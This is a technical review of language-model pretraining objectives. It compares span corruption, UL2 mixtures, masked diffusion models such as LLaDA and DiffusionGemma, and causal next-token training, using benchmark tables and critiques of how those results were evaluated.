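With an ordinary classifier, GLM was no better than BERT, so the experiment doesn't show that GLM's vectors held more useful information. GLM did better when the task resembled its pretraining, especially when the answer was several tokens long, which BERT handles poorly.

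A GLM trained on both objectives did moderately worse at each task than a model of the same size trained for that task alone. When trained only on short blanks, GLM could not continue text, and its perplexity was above 100. Du and colleagues then spent half of the training on single blanks that covered 50% to 100% of a text. This model could generate text, but it predicted text worse than a GPT of the same size, and its SuperGLUE score fell from 77.0 to 75.7. With 1.25 times as many parameters, it came close to GPT at prediction and scored 78.0 on SuperGLUE.

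### UL2's seven kinds of gap

In *UL2*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google (2022) trained a model to predict text hidden in seven ways, mixed in roughly equal shares. Two are ordinary span corruption, which hides 15% of the text in runs that average 3 or 8 tokens. Four are extreme versions that hide half of the text or use runs of about 64 tokens. The last, a form of prefix language modeling, hides the final quarter of the text. A marker at the start of each example identifies the type, and users can add the same marker to a prompt after training.

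They compared the mixture with simpler objectives in decoders of 167 million parameters, each trained on 32 billion tokens. In the table, "one example" means a prompt with one worked example, and the summaries' score measures overlap with a reference summary. (The perplexities are converted from the logarithms in the paper.)

| Objective | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned | SuperGLUE, one example | Summaries, one example | Perplexity |
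|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 62.2 | 39.2 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| Prefix language modeling | 62.4 | 42.5 | 1.1 | 12.7 |
| Span corruption | 67.7 | 38.5 | 1.2 | 37.3 |
| Half next-token, half span corruption | 63.4 | 40.8 | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| UL2 | 65.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 10.4 |

After fine-tuning, UL2 scored 3.3 points higher than next-token prediction, and it predicted text equally well. Every model except the pure next-token one used bidirectional attention over the input, but UL2 also beat prefix language modeling, which had the same attention, by 3.1 points. Span corruption alone still gave the best fine-tuned score and by far the worst perplexity. UL2 computes its loss only on the hidden tokens, so its good perplexity is hard to explain by loss density alone. A more likely reason is that some of its gaps are long enough to train it to write continuous text, as the blanks in GLM's second version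 did.

Tay and colleagues report an average gain of 76% over a GPT-like decoder. The raw scores are a better guide, because the 76% is for the encoder-decoder version of UL2, which has twice as many parameters, and the figure averages percentage gains on tasks where the decoder scored close to zero. On one of them, a rise from 0.2 to 6.5 counts as a 3,150% gain.

Changing the mixture can improve results after fine-tuning but worsen results from one example. Leaving the prefix task out of one version raised the fine-tuned SuperGLUE score from 71.9 to 73.7 but lowered the one-example summarization score from 4.1 to 2.6. With a larger encoder-decoder of about a billion parameters, UL2 scored 83.3 after fine-tuning, compared with 84.7 for T5's span corruption, but 45.4 with one example, compared with 29.4. Later work moved back towards plain next-token prediction. According to *Birdie* (2024),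 a 2023 version of UL2 for decoders added it to the mixture and used fewer kinds of gap.

### A small dose for PaLM

The largest test of mixing started from PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter next-token decoder. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM on 1.3 billion more tokens from the same training text, about 0.16% of its original training, and called the result U-PaLM. Half of the examples used prefix language modeling, a quarter had short gaps to fill, and a quarter had long ones. They also switched to bidirectional attention over the input.

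| Test | PaLM | U-PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| Commonsense questions | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| SuperGLUE, fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| SuperGLUE, fine-tuned, 62 billion parameters | 89.5 | 91.4 |

"Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute" reports that a half-trained copy of PaLM, after brief further training on a mix of next-token prediction and filling in masked spans, matched the finished model's average score on 26 tasks. Training PaLM this way would have saved about 4.4 million hours on Google's AI chips.

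These gains are surprisingly large for so little training, and filling in gaps may not explain all of them. The attention pattern changed at the same time, and Tay and colleagues suggest that this explains the big gains on tasks such as following a list of directions. They also lowered the learning rate a hundredfold during the extra phase, which can improve a model whatever the objective. They compared the result with PaLM's own training curve, so the comparison doesn't show what the same short phase of next-token training would have done. They picked the 21 hard tasks partly because PaLM did badly on them, and scores on tasks picked that way tend to rise by chance on a second test.

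U-PaLM could also fill gaps after this short phase, whereas OpenAI's models needed up to 50 billion extra tokens to do it well. These findings are compatible because Tay and colleagues show a few successful examples, while Bavarian and colleagues measured how much extra training a model needs to match one trained to fill gaps from the start. Bavarian and colleagues also found that a small amount of fine-tuning gives a model some ability to fill gaps.

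### Ten million words

Mixing looks most clearly useful when text is scarce. The yearly BabyLM challenge limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. GPT-BERT, the model described in Charpentier and Samuel's *GPT or BERT* (2024), won both text-only tracks in 2024. Its training data contains two copies of every text, one for next-token prediction and one with hidden words. The model predicts each hidden word from the position before it, as in MNTP, so both tasks use the same output. GPT-BERT averaged 75.7 over four tests when trained on 100 million words and 70.4 when trained on 10 million, and it beat versions trained on either objective alone.

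In *AntLM*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2024) alternate between the two objectives. Their best model trained on 10 million words, with 6 epochs of next-token prediction, 60 of masking and 6 more of next-token prediction. It averaged 66.0, which was 2.2 points above their masked baseline. Nearly all of the gain came from a test in which the model picks the grammatical sentence of two (72.3 against 62.6), and the model did worse than the baseline on another grammar test (62.6 against 65.4). Compared with a masked model that also trained for 72 epochs, the average gain on the three tests they reported was 1.0 point.

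*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that combining the objectives clearly helps, and entrants have kept using GPT-BERT since. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), models from 2025 added a rule that hides easily guessed words less often. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) adapts the design for the 2026 contest. But the contest's 100 million words are only about a thousandth of the text used in the matched experiments at OpenAI and Meta. A model that trains on a small text many times can benefit from seeing it in two forms, and that benefit may shrink when new text is plentiful.

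### Mixed objectives in current models

Google still uses UL2 to turn its Gemma decoders into encoder-decoders. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) copies the decoder's weights into both halves of the new network, continues pretraining, and compares UL2 with prefix language modeling. Prefix language modeling is close to what the decoder already does, so it is easy to add distillation, which also trains the new model to match the old one's probabilities.

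That first comparison was mixed, but the results were clearer for the small successor models, built from Gemma 3. In *T5Gemma 2* (2025), UL2 without distillation consistently beat prefix language modeling with distillation in models with up to a billion parameters each in the encoder and decoder. Adding distillation to UL2 gained only about 0.4 points at the largest of these sizes. Since UL2 won without a teacher, its gap-filling probably contributed to the advantage. Both T5Gemma families are open-weight models with a documented infilling objective.

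Closed developers rarely disclose their training objectives in such detail. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it had pretrained the model to predict the next token but withheld further details of the training method. In 2022, the company had recommended training future next-token models to fill in the middle of a text by default, and it offered its best infilling model to customers. Infilling training doesn't change scores on standard benchmarks, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether a closed model has had it.

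## Can masked training produce a competitive text generator?

Masked training can produce a good text generator if training covers every masking ratio. The best model trained this way from scratch scores about as well on some tests as a causal model of similar size from 2024, but it falls behind it after instruction training. The fastest generators of 2026 are also trained to repair corrupted text, but the strongest open one was converted from an ordinary decoder and lost some quality as a result.

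BERT's training always leaves most of a text visible, but a text generator starts with nothing. Masked diffusion removes this mismatch. The term "diffusion" comes from image generators, which learn to remove random noise from a picture in small steps. In text, the placeholder serves as the noise.

### A random masking ratio and a bound on probability

For each text, the training program draws a ratio r at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability r, and has the model predict the hidden ones. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used this loss to train LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters:

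$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i \in M_r} -\log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_r)\right] \;\ge\; -\log p(x_1, \dots, x_T)$$

M_r is the set of hidden positions, and x̃_r is the text with placeholders at those positions. The right-hand side is the negative log-probability of the whole text, which a next-token model minimizes directly. Dividing by r turns the sum over hidden tokens into an estimate for the whole text, which puts all ratios on the same scale. For example, a 1,000-token text has about 900 hidden tokens at a ratio of 0.9 and about 100 at 0.1. On average, the loss covers half of the tokens.

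The loss is an upper bound because averaging over all ratios is equivalent to averaging over all orders in which a model could reveal the tokens one by one. In the toy language of "yes" and "no", the masked model gave "yes yes" a probability of 0.81 or 0.01, depending on which word it predicted first. A program that picks the order by tossing a coin writes "yes yes" with a probability of 0.41, so the true negative logarithm is 0.89. The loss instead averages the negative logarithms for the two orders, 0.21 and 4.61, to get 2.41. If the two orders agreed, the loss would equal the true value. Such contradictions no longer prevent the model from having a proper probability distribution, because the writing procedure defines one, but they loosen the bound.

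### Writing a sentence in three steps

To write, the program starts with a row of placeholders. At each step, the model predicts all the hidden words at once, and the program keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and hides the rest again. Suppose it writes six words in three steps:

| Step | Text going in | Predictions for the gaps | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (gap) (gap) (gap) (gap) (gap) (gap) | The 0.8, early 0.4, bird 0.6, gets 0.3, the 0.5, bird 0.2 | The, bird |
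| 2 | The (gap) bird (gap) (gap) (gap) | early 0.9, gets 0.4, the 0.8, worm 0.7 | early, the |
| 3 | The early bird (gap) the (gap) | catches 0.6, worm 0.9 | catches, worm |

The masked model produces six words in three runs of the network, while a causal model needs six runs. But it predicts "catches" and "worm" in the same step, so neither choice can depend on the other. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives "she sell", a mixture of "she sells" and "they sell", as an example of the errors this can cause. Using more steps reduces these errors but takes more time.

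The rule for choosing which predicted words to keep has a large effect. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, LLaDA scored 52.3 when it kept predictions at random and 64.7 when it kept the most confident ones. After instruction training, the same confidence rule lowered the score from 72.0 to 12.9. Short answers in that training ended with long runs of end markers, so the model predicted these markers with high confidence and filled its answers with them. Generating blocks of 32 tokens from left to right and applying the confidence rule within each block raised the score to 73.8.

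### LLaDA against Llama

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, with bidirectional attention throughout. They compared it with two of Meta's causal models, using the same test procedure for all three:

| | LLaDA, 8 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 15 trillion | 2 trillion |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 65.4 | 45.9 |
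| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 72.5 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.7 | 53.1 | 14.3 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38.2 | 47.4 | 18.4 |
| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 69.9 | 50.7 | 32.5 |

LLaDA's leads in mathematics and Chinese probably come from its training text, as Nie and colleagues suspect, so the table can't show which objective is better. They also trained a causal model with about a billion non-embedding parameters, using the same data and architecture as a small LLaDA. Across six tasks, the diffusion models improved with more computation about as well as the causal ones, though they lagged on some, such as a test of physical common sense. The larger causal model used for comparison had 7 billion parameters and a somewhat different design.

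After instruction training, LLaDA scored about the same as Llama 3 on GSM8K (78.6 against 78.3) but lower on HumanEval, a programming test (47.6 against 59.8). Unlike LLaDA, Llama 3 had also gone through reinforcement learning.

### The reversal curse

A causal model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is, a failure researchers named the reversal curse in 2023. Next-token training makes this likely. From "Twinkle, twinkle, little star, how I wonder what you are", a causal model learns to predict the second line from the first, but its loss doesn't train it to predict the first from the second. Masked diffusion trains both directions because it sometimes hides words of the first line while the second is visible.

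Nie and colleagues tested this with 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave the model one line and asked for the next or previous line, without any fine-tuning.

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.9 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | 48.8 | 42.4 | 6.4 |

LLaDA recalls the previous line of a poem nearly as well as the next, as the theory predicts. Its lead on previous lines is less impressive than Nie and colleagues suggest. With 496 questions, chance alone could produce its 4.4-point lead over Qwen2.5, though probably not its 8.1-point lead over GPT-4o. LLaDA is also much worse than both models at recalling next lines. The reversal curse therefore comes from training on text in one order, but a large causal model can lose almost half of its accuracy when asked for previous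 lines and still come close to LLaDA.

Masking may not be the only remedy, because fill-in-the-middle training also teaches a decoder to predict earlier text from later text. Nie and colleagues didn't test a decoder trained that way.

### A stronger model trained from scratch

*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA that has the same number of non-embedding parameters but was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The table shows averages over eight tests before instruction training and seven after. Dream is the converted Qwen2.5 that DiffEmbed was based on.

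| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 51.1 | 54.5 |
| Dream | 61.4 | 60.2 |
| iLLaDA | 63.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (causal) | 63.3 | 77.1 |

The tie between iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 in the first column depends on how researchers tested Qwen2.5. The iLLaDA paper takes Qwen2.5's scores from the Dream paper. The original LLaDA paper lists higher scores for Qwen2.5 on all eight tests, taken from other publications. Their average of 69.6 would put Qwen2.5 almost 6 points ahead. Neither set of scores is wrong, because the higher ones often came from prompts with more worked examples.

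After instruction training, iLLaDA trailed Qwen2.5 by 10 points, and by about 19 on the harder mathematics test and on HumanEval. Nie, Min and colleagues attribute much of this gap to Qwen2.5's reinforcement learning. They didn't train a matching causal model because they used their computing time to train on the 12 trillion tokens.

The same family has also grown. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled it up to 100 billion parameters.

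### How much more pretraining diffusion needs

According to a widely quoted estimate, a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much computation as a causal model to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, tested this estimate with about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. At each of five amounts of computation, they trained models of many sizes, found the lowest loss, and fitted a curve through the results. They then calculated how much less computation a causal model needed to reach the same loss.

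| Diffusion model | How they scored it | Computation relative to a causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | upper bound | 17.8 times |
| Whole text at once | exact probability | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | exact probability | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | exact probability | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | exact probability | 3.0 times |

The first two rows score the same trained models in different ways. The bound averages over random orders, but in practice the most confident prediction is revealed first. This rule fixes one order for each text, so the chain rule gives an exact probability, as it does for a causal model. About a third of the original gap came from scoring the models in orders that aren't used to generate text.

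The models in the other rows use block diffusion, writing blocks from left to right and filling each one by diffusion. They can store their results for finished blocks, which restores most of the benefit of caching. They also use an encoder for the finished text and a smaller decoder for the current block, so each training step takes less computation.

A block of one token would be ordinary next-token prediction, so shrinking the blocks makes the model more like the next-token models it is compared with. The trend in the table therefore doesn't mean that masking itself is catching up. Blocks of four tokens still take three times the computation and lose most of the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

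### Starting from a causal model

Converting a trained decoder into a masked diffusion model avoids most of the compute needed to train one from scratch. *PreDiff-LM* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-2 models. Its main experiment used the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 and Wikipedia text to compare attention patterns for the converted model. In the PreDiff-LM design, the prompt keeps the causal attention GPT-2 was trained with, while each word being generated can attend to the prompt and to the other generated positions on both sides of it.

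| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Masked diffusion from scratch (110 million parameters) | 51.2 |
| GPT-2 weights, bidirectional attention everywhere | 34.1 |
| GPT-2 weights, causal attention in the prompt | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 trained further on next-token prediction | 18.9 |

The second and third rows differ only in attention, so keeping the prompt causal improved the score by 5.4 points. The pretrained weights helped more. PreDiff-LM got below a perplexity of 50 in 8,000 steps, while Yao and colleagues say the model trained from scratch needed about 350,000. That comparison is rough because the model trained from scratch is smaller and its final score in their table is slightly above 50. A better test froze the GPT-2 weights and trained only the added parts. After 10,000 steps, perplexity was 185.6, compared with 36.4 when all the weights were trained. The causal weights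 are therefore a good starting point for diffusion, but they need further training to do it well.

In the last row, next-token prediction stayed ahead of the converted models when both had the same data and the same amount of extra training. The gap narrowed from 14.1 points for the smallest GPT-2 to 2.0 points for the one with 774 million parameters. However, Yao and colleagues had no matched causal model at the largest size, and they don't predict that the converted models will overtake next-token models.

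PreDiff-LM wasn't reliably faster than GPT-2 either. With 32 steps for 256 tokens, it generated 450 tokens a second, while GPT-2 with a cache generated 1,120. With eight steps, it generated 1,800 tokens a second at a perplexity of 35.4.

### The strongest diffusion models in late 2026

Google released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) advertised speeds up to four times higher in *DiffusionGemma*. Google DeepMind built the model from Gemma 4, a decoder with 25 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for any one token. The conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). The model writes text in blocks of 256 tokens and usually finishes each block in about 12 runs.

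DiffusionGemma's training replaces words with random words from the vocabulary instead of placeholders, and at each step the model can overwrite any word in the block. Kuleshov and colleagues write that masked models typically train faster and predict text better, while random words make it easier to correct mistakes and write in few steps. In one example, the prompt asked for the answer to a calculation before the reasoning. Gemma 4 began with −1 and corrected itself at the end. DiffusionGemma also had −1 in its first step, but changed it to the correct −25 as it developed the reasoning in the same block. Both models had their thinking mode off, and a causal model can also avoid the error by working through the problem first.

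The table compares the diffusion models with Gemma 4 on contest mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The averages cover the seven tests that Google used to measure speed.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average of seven | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 89.3 | 303 |
| DiffusionGemma, writing by diffusion | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 80.8 | 1,479 |
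| DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 86.3 | 204 |
| Mercury 2 | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 86.4 | 600 |
| LLaDA 2.1, 100 billion | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 59.7 | 375 |

These speeds are only roughly comparable. Gemma 4 used a small model to draft tokens for the large one to check, LLaDA 2.1 ran on eight newer chips instead of one, and Google measured Mercury 2, a closed model from the company Inception, through its public service.

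Gemma 4 lost more than 8 points on average when it was converted to diffusion, but it became almost five times faster. The third row uses the same weights as the second, but the network writes one token at a time with causal attention. That recovers nearly two thirds of the loss, so much of the drop comes from writing many words at once rather than from knowledge lost in the conversion. Google's developers also trained the model to finish in as few steps as possible, which they say reduced quality somewhat.

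Diffusion has a speed advantage when a chip serves one user at a time. The chip then spends most of its time moving weights out of memory, so a run that handles 256 tokens takes only about three times as long as a run that handles one. With many users, a causal model can process their requests together and keep the chip busy. Above about 32 simultaneous requests, the causal model Gemma 4 produced more text in total than the diffusion model, because diffusion does more arithmetic per token.

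Mercury 3, Inception's newest model, is more than 40 times larger than Inception's first. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, from October 2026, reports that it generates 1,068 tokens a second and costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens. Inception says it matches or beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 at four to eight times their speed, though these are OpenAI's and Anthropic's fast models, not their strongest. The announcement doesn't explain how the training corrupts text, so Mercury 3 is evidence for diffusion in general more than for masking.

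No frontier developer appears to use a diffusion model as its main model. Google calls DiffusionGemma experimental and writes that causal models dominate the field. OpenAI measures its base models by next-token loss.

### What still favours causal models

LLaDA and iLLaDA show that a model can learn to write without next-token prediction. Neither was trained on that objective, and both can hold a conversation, solve mathematics problems and write programs. The difficulty of caching is also a weaker objection than it was for BERT, since caching only requires a model to write blocks of text in order, and it can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

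The case for next-token prediction is now about compute and quality. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a masked model needed at least three times as much pretraining to match a causal model's predictions, and eight times as much with blocks of 32 tokens. Developers can avoid the extra pretraining by converting a decoder into a masked model, but then most of the training is still next-token prediction. Large providers also serve far more than 32 people at once, which removes much of masked generation's speed advantage.

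Reinforcement learning is also harder for diffusion models. Kuleshov and colleagues explain that it requires the probability of a written answer, which is generally impractical to compute for these models, so developers use estimates. Google still combined reinforcement learning with DiffusionGemma's training for speed, so the difficulty can be overcome.

DiffusionGemma can still write token by token, and Google suggests sending urgent requests to the faster diffusion mode and difficult ones to the slower, more accurate token-by-token mode.
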